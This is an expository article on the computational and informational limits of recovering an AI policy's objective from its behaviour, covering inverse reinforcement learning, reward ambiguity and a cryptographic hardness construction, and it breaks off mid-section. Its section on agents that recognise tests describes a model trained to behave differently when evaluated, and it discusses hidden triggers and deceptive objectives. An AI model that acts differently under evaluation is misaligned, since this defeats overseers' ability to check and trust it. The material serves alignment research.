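# Computational limits on recovering a learned objective from a policy's behaviour

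## What it means to recover an objective, and what counts as efficient

Recovering an objective means inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Economists similarly infer preferences from purchases. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its standard form in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on inferring preferences from human behaviour, they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain a reward function for training a machine. More recently, machines have become the agents under observation. Developers choose the reward that an AI system trains on, but nobody writes the trained system's objective by hand, so an auditor may want to recover it.

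An objective is identifiable if an observer with unlimited computing power could determine it from the available data, up to differences that do not matter. If several meaningfully different objectives fit the data equally well, no amount of computation will single one out. Even when an objective is identifiable, an observer with limited computing power may be unable to recover it because the computation would take too long to be practical.

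### Policies, rewards and their inversion

The usual model of an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has seen. If the agent sees the whole state, the policy can depend on the state alone. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses a more general version in which the agent gets only a noisy observation of the state, so its policy takes the full history of observations and actions as input.

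*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook by Kevin Murphy, has an example small enough to work by hand. Five squares stand in a column. The agent starts on one of the middle three and can move up or down; the top and bottom squares end the game. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The value of a square under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, and with best play after the first move, the two actions are worth this much:

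| Starting square | Move up | Move down |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Lower | 0.81 | 1 |

An optimal policy picks the highest number in every row, which here means moving down everywhere. The best achievable values V satisfy an equation due to Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state ].

Changing the discount factor γ can change the behaviour even when the reward stays the same. At γ = 1 delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward, so up and down are equally good from the middle square. At γ = 0 the agent has a reason to prefer one move to the other only in the lower square. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine behaviour. The planner is the map from an objective to a policy, and it includes the agent's mistakes and biases. One common model of an imperfect planner, the Boltzmann policy, picks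 better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best. In Murphy's figures, at one setting of the randomness, an agent choosing between actions worth 4 and 6 takes the better one 88% of the time, but only 55% of the time if they are worth 4.9 and 5.1. An observer can therefore learn something about how much the agent has at stake from how often it makes such mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes the input as a decision process without its reward function, demonstrations from the agent's policy, and a model of how the agent behaves. The output is either a reward function that explains the demonstrations or the "feasible set" of all reward functions that do. Many methods narrow the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted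 sum of known features and recovering only the weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the matching condition that an agent optimising the recovered weights should encounter each feature as often, on average, as the observed agent does. The same paper notes that a reward of zero everywhere also explains any behaviour, an ambiguity that more computing time would not resolve.

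*IR³* (2026) applies the method beyond grids, to a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that rewards responses people like. The method trains a reward function to pick out the tuned model's one response from a set of responses by the untuned model. The resulting reward accounts for the change in behaviour but may differ from the reward used in training.

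### Why the objective may differ from the training reward

Training selects policies that score well, but a policy can score well while serving an objective other than the score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, so the training score cannot favour either. Agents with these two objectives would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. When the trained network itself searches through possible plans, Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion it uses to choose among them its mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning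 (IRL) would return. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective (to behave like a bottle cap), so having one does not set a system apart. Levine notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning often do not adopt the training reward as their own objective, especially once their surroundings change. "Objective" therefore means the reward or utility function that the agent's choices serve, whatever the agent was trained on.

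### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and cryptography

An algorithm is usually called "efficient", in the formal sense, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Solving N linear equations in N unknowns is efficient in this sense because it takes about N³ steps. Trying every setting of N switches takes 2ᴺ steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of N and is already about 10³⁰ when N is 100. Polynomial-time algorithms can still be impractical. In *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (first published in 1995), Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) complained that the polynomial-time methods then available for decision processes were too slow for anyone to use.

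The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula such as "(x or y) and (not x or z)" can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A proposed setting can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly for every formula. Satisfiability is also NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether such problems have polynomial-time algorithms, and *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still described it as unsolved on 28 November. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that a research version of Anthropic's model Claude separated VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, that same month, though the proof leaves P versus NP open.

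Researchers prove NP-hardness by reduction. They translate each instance of a known hard problem, in polynomial time, into an instance of the new problem, in such a way that solving the new one solves the old. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, give a neat one. Take any formula and build a world in which the first move draws a random setting of its variables. The second move leads to the goal if that setting satisfies the formula and to a dead end if it does not. The plan "move twice" then succeeds with a probability equal to the share of settings that satisfy the formula. Anyone who could compute that probability quickly could solve satisfiability by looking whether it exceeds zero. (Goldsmith and colleagues use the construction to prove something stronger, hardness for a class called PP that contains NP.)

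NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. Unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but these may be rare. The simplex method, a popular procedure for optimising under linear constraints, performs well in practice, but Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that one version of it takes exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems, as Littman and colleagues recount. Average-case hardness is difficulty on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. This distinction came up in response to Vanessa Kosoy's *IRL is hard*, a post that uses encryption to build an environment in which IRL fails. A commenter objected that satisfiability solvers are quite useful despite NP-hardness. Kosoy replied that if cryptography is possible at all, then by a result of Impagliazzo and Levin there are nearly uniform distributions on which NP-complete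 problems (those both NP-hard and in NP) are hard on average. Both points can be true, but neither establishes whether a trained agent resembles the hard inputs or the easy ones.

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, since a cipher that protects only a few keys is useless. It relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying large primes is a familiar candidate. A laptop can multiply two 135-digit primes in an instant. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring one such 270-digit product in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computation (the work of one graphics processor over 30 years) and software adapted by Claude. A whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes, so the product determines the factors, and only limited computing power can prevent an observer from finding them.

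Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, P and NP differ, so a hardness result built on cryptography assumes more than one built on NP-hardness. Particular candidates can also be broken. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* listed 2048-bit RSA as unbroken on 1 December 2026, while according to headlines from the same days collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, Anthropic announced theoretical flaws in quantum-resistant schemes. A theorem that assumes only that some one-way function exists does not depend on any particular candidate.

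In Eisele's illustration of public-key encryption, anyone can write to a spy using the spy's public key, but reading the message requires the matching private key. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Under a good encryption scheme that mixes in fresh random bits, an encrypted "yes" and an encrypted "no" are indistinguishable to anyone without the private key. In Kosoy's construction, an agent's objective takes the place of that "yes" or "no".

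### Polynomial in what?

The length of the input depends on how the world is described. A flat description lists every state and every transition probability. Littman and colleagues show that, given a flat description with N states and M actions, one can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in N, M and the number of bits in each entry. But few interesting worlds are described this way. A state is usually a combination of features, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. Goldsmith and colleagues use the example of a beach with two yes-or-no variables, whether one has dug a moat and whether one has built a sandcastle, which give four states. A world with n such variables has 2ⁿ states. At n = 300 that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet a succinct description,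 which gives rules for how each action affects each variable, can fit on a few pages.

An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the length of the description. Goldsmith and colleagues report that deciding whether a good enough plan exists takes polynomial time in a flat world, but in a succinct one is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP has been proved strictly larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the succinct problem. Writing down the policy can be just as hard, since *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) proves that some optimal policies take exponential space even in compressed form.

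Those limits apply to planning and do not transfer directly to someone observing an agent that already acts. A trained network has a fixed size and produces each action fairly quickly, so it cannot be one of these exponentially large policies. Hardness results are more informative about the observer's problem when the agent, the environment and the objective all run in polynomial time and only the inference is slow. In *IRL is hard*, all three run in polynomial time, and a single bit of the objective is unknown.

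### What the observer can do, and what the observer wants

Under passive observation, the observer watches the agent act in whatever situations arise and cannot influence them. Kosoy's observer, the "Student", watches this way for a polynomial number of episodes. Query access lets the observer run the policy on situations it chooses. Levine describes a theorem of Richens and Everitt that depends on query access. The observer varies the probability that a hidden condition holds, notes where a medical agent switches from one treatment to another, and uses the agent's known utility function to solve for its implicit estimate of what the treatments do. Weight access gives the observer the full description of the policy, which for a neural network is its architecture and all its learned parameters. It includes query access, because the observer can run the network. Neither query access nor weight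 access makes it feasible to try all 2ⁿ situations. Weight access does provide information that behaviour may not, such as whether the network searches through plans, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as a property of internal structure.

Some observers want to find an objective from the evidence, while others want to check whether a policy serves an objective that someone else has proposed. Checking is easy in a flat world. The observer solves N linear equations to get the policy's value in every state, then tests whether a different action in any state would do better, which takes about M × N² further steps. If none would, the policy is optimal for that objective. In a succinct world, even computing the policy's value can be intractable, as the "move twice" plan shows. The NP pattern of solutions that are hard to find but easy to check therefore does not necessarily hold for objectives.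 Passing the check also has limited meaning, because the all-zero reward passes for any policy.

Predicting what the agent will do is a different task, and it doesn't require recovering an objective. Behaviour cloning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts with IRL, copies the expert's choices directly. Given example routes through a city, it learns which way to turn, whereas IRL infers what makes a route good. Apprenticeship learning falls between the two. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes its aim as finding a reward function that is useful for matching the behaviour, whether or not it is the right one.

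A policy trained on the wrong reward can perform surprisingly well. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward function on a small grid where an agent should reach a goal square. The learned function gave reward whenever no goal square was visible, which during training happened only when the agent stood on the goal. Policies trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one, even on a new grid with two goals. Michaud and colleagues note that these policies would fail in a world containing an object that deletes the goals. They also illustrate the opposite case, knowing the objective without being able to predict the behaviour, with Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a passenger in a strange city who cannot predict the driver's turns but knows that the car will end up at the airport.

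Even when an observer knows an agent's objective, prediction can fail for lack of data. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise a utility the observer knows. The AI knows the treatments' exact effects in the population it trained on, but must now treat patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the world that agree on every observation so far. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%; under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, so cannot rule out either choice, even with a faster computer. In other cases past data do limit what the AI might do, and Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which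 an observer can rule out at least one action in advance.

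## The view that behaviour does not determine the objective

An observer inferring an objective can run out of data, as Bellot and colleagues' observer did when predicting behaviour. In the strongest version of this argument, the observer has the agent's complete policy and unlimited computing power, so further observation would add nothing, yet many objectives still fit the policy.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

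*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first characterises every reward for which a given policy is optimal, and only then gives algorithms for choosing one. The set always includes the all-zero reward. It also includes every positive rescaling of its members, since tripling all rewards triples the value of every plan and so preserves their ranking. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the ranking if the task never ends, because every plan gains equally. If the task can end, the constant may change the optimal behaviour completely. Suppose every move in Murphy's column of five squares earned an extra 1. Stepping onto the bottom square would then earn 2 and end the game, while wandering among the middle squares forever would be worth 10 at γ = 0.9, so the agent would never finish.

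Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, a hall and a library. At each step it either stays or walks to the other room. It earns 1 for each step it stays in the library and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Suppose also that the hall has a potential of 0 and the library a potential of 20.

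| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to library | 0 | 18 |
| Stay in the library | 1 | −1 |
| Library to hall | 0 | −20 |

The reward for staying in the library is positive in the original and negative in the shaped version, but the best policy under both is to go to the library and stay there. From the hall, going at once is worth 9 under either reward, and waiting one step first is worth 8.1. In the library, staying is worth 10 and leaving 8.1 under the original reward, compared with −10 and −11.9 under the shaped reward, so leaving is worth 1.9 less than staying in both cases. The difference is the same because each step subtracts what the previous step added for the room it entered, so along any route only the potential of the starting room remains.

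*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains with infinite data. An optimal policy reveals which actions are best but not by how much, so stretching or shrinking the gaps between good and bad actions also leaves the policy unchanged. A Boltzmann policy reveals more, because the frequency of its mistakes reflects those gaps. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value relative to the best one and β sets how reliably the agent prefers better actions. If the observer knows β, this rules out rescaling and leaves only shaping and "redistribution", which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If β is unknown, rescaling is possible again, because tripling the reward and dividing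 β by three gives the same policy.

An expert's mistakes can help the observer infer its reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated experts on a small grid with a large reward, a small reward and a hole. The rational expert always detours around the hole to the large reward, so its route doesn't show whether the small reward is worth anything. A short-sighted expert goes for the small reward whenever it is worth more than zero. For all but one of the biases tested, some settings made inference more accurate than full rationality did. However, the observer has to know which bias the expert has, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann drop.

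### Policy = planner(reward)

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write an agent's policy as π = p(R), where R is the reward and p is the planner. The observer knows π and the environment perfectly, and looks for a pair (p, R) that produces π.

The "no free lunch" theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p (a map from rewards to policies) satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p ignore the reward and always output π. No behaviour therefore rules out any reward unless we make assumptions about the planner. Observing an agent known to be rational under every possible set of transition rules would remove the older ambiguities, apart from harmless ones such as scale. These observations don't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward can also produce whatever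 the agent does in each new environment.

An assistant that knows an agent's reward only through the agent's behaviour could serve that agent very badly. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best achievable result for a given reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Everitt and colleagues (2017), which states that for any policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Since the agent's behaviour excludes no reward, the assistant cannot rule out that this is the agent's reward.

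One of their examples is less artificial. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and calling is rational under each, given what she would believe about Bob's hand in that case. Her behaviour in other hands might show which reward she has, but only to someone who already assumes a good deal about how people think.

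For any policy at all, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs. Each reproduces the policy perfectly, but they differ in what would happen if a competent planner took over the reward:

| Planner | Reward | A competent planner with this reward would |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | copy the agent |
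| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | never do what the agent does |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and outputs the policy | 0 everywhere | do anything |

### Why simplicity does not exclude the degenerate pairs

These pairs look contrived, and the usual remedy for contrived hypotheses is Occam's razor, a preference for simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They argue that no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy, because running the pair's planner on its reward produces the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so by this argument all three are close to the simplest pairs available.

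Preferring simpler explanations also does not distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the reward's sign before applying p. The second pair is at most slightly longer to describe. Describing an agent as competently pursuing R is therefore about as simple as describing it as pursuing −R and getting every decision exactly wrong.

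Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of a human would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Judgements of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to another. This evidence is about humans and carries over poorly to machines. A trained network might compute its actions from a compact objective, in which case the true pair could be as short as any other. Even then, Occam's razor could not single out the true pair, because the degenerate pairs would be equally short.

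Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct pair has the one-character name "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which turning any fitting pair into a degenerate or sign-reversed one adds at most a small number c of bits. Even a small c can matter, because under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, a difference of 20 bits amounts to odds of about a million to one. A simplicity prior could in principle favour the correct pair that strongly without contradicting the theorem. But the preference would come from the language, and the agent's behaviour does not indicate which language to use.

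Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. The greedy planner is slow because it runs the policy once for every available action to find which one is rewarded, so a measure that counts time might penalise it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, which add either the running time or its logarithm to the program's length. Neither penalises the indifferent pair, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also avoid the penalty if the planner may read the reward's source code, because it can then recognise that the reward is a wrapper around the policy and run the policy only once. The proof for these two pairs is only a sketch, but the result for the indifferent pair does not depend on it.

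Penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward does not work either, because in each degenerate pair either the planner or the reward is trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest. There is also no obvious reason why an agent's goals should be as complicated as its reasoning.

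The observer instead needs a "normative assumption", Armstrong and Mindermann's term for a belief about the reward or the planner that no observation could supply. One example is the assumption that the agent is noisily rational, which excludes the agent that gets everything wrong. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where those people go wrong. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states that the planner and reward together contain strictly more information than the policy, but that an observer who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. This deduction fails for an indifferent planner, and even a rational planner leaves shaping undetermined. An observer who wrongly assumes that a systematically biased agent is noisily rational will mistake its repeated errors for preferences.

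### Beliefs as well as goals

The planner also contains the agent's beliefs, so the same behaviour can often be explained by either a false belief or a different goal. Levine imagines a delivery drone that leaves a pizza in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of causing accidents might do the same. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) finds this a practical obstacle to diagnosing such agents, because outputs alone are not enough to tell whether an agent misjudged its situation or had the wrong preferences, and the two problems need different repairs.

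McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, examine how widely a system can be explained by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They assume an observer who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. An interpretation consists of an environment that the system supposedly believes it inhabits and an event that counts as success. It fits if the system's policy maximises the probability that success occurs at least once.

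Every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial. Every deterministic policy even has an interpretation under which it is the only optimal policy, in which the system believes that any deviation would make success permanently impossible. So an observer cannot establish that something is an agent by finding goals and beliefs that fit its behaviour. The goals and beliefs that fit are also not unique. In classical utility theory, a person's preferences determine the utility function up to simple changes such as scale, but here the competing interpretations can be "of very different character". This ambiguity goes further than in the usual IRL problem, where the observer knows the environment and is uncertain only about the reward. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one interpretation as more natural or useful than another, and a belief that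 any deviation rules out success would rarely be a useful explanation of a real agent's behaviour.

The same gap arises in training an AI to report its beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment and call the agent honest if its answers report those beliefs. Suppose developers train a weather reporter using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, then ask whether the sun was shining, which they cannot check. An honest agent gives its best guess, while another agent gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. The two earned the same score in training if the developers judged correctly there. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest agent.

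Even a correctly inferred goal may not belong to the system. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) examines experiments on deception by language models. Some give evidence that a deceptive objective causes the output, but none shows that the objective originated in the model rather than entirely outside it.

### Agents that can recognise a test

So far the observer has known the whole policy. A real evaluator sees a finite number of interactions, and the agent may be able to tell that they are tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this case from three assumptions:

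- The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The agent's policy may depend on cues that correlate with being tested.
- Two hypotheses about the agent's alignment predict the same behaviour throughout the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these conditions, no behavioural test can identify which hypothesis is true. If two agents behave identically in every tested interaction, any given set of test results is equally likely from either agent, so no analysis of the results can beat guessing. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to follow one policy when its prompt signalled an evaluation and another when it did not.

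The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. This assumption can hold even when an agent does not recognise tests, as with the maze agents that Hubinger and colleagues describe, which trained only where every door was red. Recognition makes the problem harder to fix, because an agent that can recognise one test of a given kind can recognise more tests of that kind. In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, agents crossed lava on a bridge that always had guardrails during testing and had them half the time afterwards. A robust agent and one that took shortcuts where guardrails were sparse both failed in about 0.01% of test episodes. After testing, the robust agent failed in 0.02% of episodes and the other in 48%.

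Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and does not conclude that tests are useless, since they find real failures and limit what an agent does under the tested conditions. The same paper bounds how much behaviour can differ between test and deployment. Let I be the information, in nats, that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in, given that both are equally likely. The probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), the limit is 10 percentage points, which is tight enough for a minor fault but not for a catastrophic one. Making tests more realistic lowers I, and when I is zero, the agent's average behaviour must be the same in both.

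Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on the shortage of data. Suppose some feature of the input triggers unsafe behaviour, and that it appears in a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of real ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, an evaluator drawing test inputs at random needs about 3/ε of them, or 3 million for a one-in-a-million trigger. Any estimate of the harm in deployment after m tests has an expected error, in the worst case, of at least

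(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ,

where L is how much worse the agent behaves when triggered, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a trigger in one test input in 10,000 and half of real inputs, 1,000 tests and L = 1, the error is at least 0.11. Srivastava's corresponding bound for an evaluator who chooses inputs freely is much weaker, because it shrinks along with ε. Lack of data does not by itself produce the large gap between testing and deployment in that case, and Srivastava turns to cryptographic assumptions to get it.

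### When the ambiguity matters

A defender of IRL can reply that most of these ambiguities make no difference. Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Nearly all the kinds of data they study meet this criterion when the purpose is to compute an optimal policy for the environment in which the observer collected the data. In the two-room example, either reward predicts where the agent will go. Even Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs predict the agent's behaviour, since each reproduces the policy exactly.

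Rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. Suppose pressing a button sends an agent to room A or room B with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for arriving in either room. Another gives 101 for A and −99 for B. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. If someone rewires the button so that it always leads to B, pressing it still yields 1 under the first reward but −99 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, one can find a reward that fits the old data and has any chosen average under the new probabilities. This requires rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to, since rewards that depend only on the current state and action can't be redistributed among outcomes. Even with that restriction, an optimal agent's behaviour barely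 constrains the reward in states it never visits, and a new environment may lead it there.

A change of planner can have the same effect. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any transition rules, but only if the discount factor stays the same. If a more patient planner, with γ = 0.99, uses the shaped reward from the two-room example, staying in the library forever incurs a total penalty of 100, while walking out incurs a single penalty of 20, so the planner leaves and remains in the hall. With the original reward, the same planner stays in the library. People may not have a constant discount factor, since behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, caring disproportionately about the near future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that for such agents IRL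 generally cannot infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

The most dangerous case is the reversed reward. Paired with a planner that gets everything wrong, it predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, but a competent machine that adopted it would work against the agent. The same problem arises when developers improve a trained agent's planning without changing its objective. Two explanations that agreed on everything the old version did may make opposite predictions about the new one.

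## The view that cryptography can hide an objective that behaviour determines

In the cases described so far, several objectives fitted the same behaviour, so faster computers would not have helped the observer. In Vanessa Kosoy's *IRL is hard*, posted on 13 September 2016, the observer knows the rules of the environment, how the agent plans, and all but one bit of the agent's reward function. A single episode contains enough information to determine that bit. But if public-key encryption is secure, an observer limited to polynomial time can do no better than guess it, even after watching a very large number of episodes.

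Computer scientists have long used cryptographic assumptions to show that learning can be hard. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) cites examples going back to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984 and adds a new one. It shows that exploring an unknown environment well enough to plan for any reward specified later can take far more computation than the corresponding prediction problem. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) proves a related exploration task intractable under an assumption about lattices, the basis of many quantum-resistant codes. Both results concern the difficulty of learning how an environment works, whereas Kosoy's observer already knows this and is trying to learn what another agent wants.

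### The game

Kosoy calls the agent the Teacher and the observer the Student. The environment consists of a Gamemaster, which runs the game, and an Adversary, whose reward is the negative of the Teacher's. The unknown bit is α. The Teacher and the Gamemaster know it, while the Student starts with even odds on 0 and 1. The Student watches the posted messages for a polynomial number of episodes and must then take over the Teacher's role. It does not see the rewards, which would reveal α.

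The game uses a "trapdoor permutation", a form of public-key encryption that turns each string of n bits into a unique string of n bits. It also uses the dot product of two bit strings, which is 0 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For example, 110·111 = 0, because both strings have a 1 in the first two positions.

Leaving the Adversary aside for a moment, an episode runs as follows.

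1. The Gamemaster generates two new key pairs and posts the public keys, b₁ and b₂.
2. The Teacher picks two random strings, x₁ and x₂, encrypts x₁ with b₁ and x₂ with b₂, and posts the ciphertexts y₁ and y₂.
3. The Gamemaster decrypts both and tosses a fair coin, β. It then posts two strings, t₁ and t₂. If β = 1, it draws them at random so that t₁·x₁ and t₂·x₂ differ. If β = 0, it draws them at random so that both dot products equal 1 − α.
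4. The Teacher opens one of the two ciphertexts by posting its number, i, and the string x that it encrypts.

The main part of the reward, r₁, gives 1 for opening a ciphertext correctly and another 1 if the dot product tᵢ·x equals α. The Teacher therefore maximises r₁ by correctly opening a ciphertext whose dot product is α. Exactly one of the two ciphertexts meets this condition when β = 1, but neither does when β = 0, so the Teacher then opens one at random.

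Choosing β by a fair coin flip hides α from the Student. If β were always 1, every opened dot product would equal α, and if β were always 0, every one would equal 1 − α, so the Student could work out α in either case. With a fair coin, the Student sees 0 and 1 with equal probability, whatever α is.

The Adversary's choices determine two penalties. Before the Teacher posts its ciphertexts, the Adversary privately sends the Gamemaster a string s of 2n bits, a bit g and a number h, which is 1 or 2. The Gamemaster publishes them at the end of the episode. The second part of the reward, r₂, is −1 if the dot product of s with the two ciphertexts, written one after the other, equals g. The third, r₃, is −1 if the Teacher opened ciphertext number h and its dot product was not α. Each is otherwise 0. In the equilibrium that Kosoy describes, the Adversary chooses s, g and h at random.

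### One episode with three-bit strings

Let α = 1, and suppose the Teacher draws x₁ = 110 and x₂ = 011. The first key encrypts 110 as 001, and the second encrypts 011 as 100. The Adversary has chosen s = 001010, g = 0 and h = 2. Together the ciphertexts form 001100, whose dot product with s is 1. That differs from g, so the Teacher avoids the r₂ penalty, and the rest depends on the coin.

| | If β = 1 | If β = 0 |
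|---|---|---|
| Gamemaster posts t₁, t₂ | 100, 011 | 111, 100 |
| t₁·x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| t₂·x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher opens | y₁, because its dot product is α | y₂, by chance |
| Dot product the Student can compute | 1 | 0 |
| Dot product of the unopened ciphertext | 0 | 0 |
| r₁, r₂, r₃ | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Total reward | 2 | 0 |

If the opened dot product is 1, as in the middle column, the Student knows that α and β are equal, but not whether both are 1 or both are 0. If it is 0, the Student knows only that they differ.

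The unopened ciphertext, by contrast, has dot product 1 − α in every episode. When β = 1, the Teacher opens the ciphertext whose dot product is α and leaves the one whose dot product is 1 − α. When β = 0, both dot products are 1 − α. The Student has the unopened ciphertext, the public key and the string t that goes with it. Exactly one string encrypts to that ciphertext, so the data determine its dot product and therefore α.

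With three bits, the Student can find that string by encrypting all eight candidates. In the middle column, it would find that 011 encrypts to y₂, compute 011·011 = 0, and conclude that α = 1. With 256-bit strings, there are about 10⁷⁷ candidates, too many to try.

The data determine α only because Kosoy's Student already knows how the Teacher plans. Without that knowledge, Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversal would apply, because an agent with the opposite value of α that always chose the worse ciphertext could produce the same messages. The remaining difficulty in recovering α is entirely computational.

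### Why a polynomial-time Student cannot read the bit

To learn α, the Student needs only one bit about the unopened string, its dot product with t. A one-way function guarantees only that the whole string is hard to recover, and some one-way functions reveal half of their input. A hard-core bit of a function f is easy to compute from the input x, but no polynomial-time algorithm can predict it from f(x) noticeably better than by guessing.

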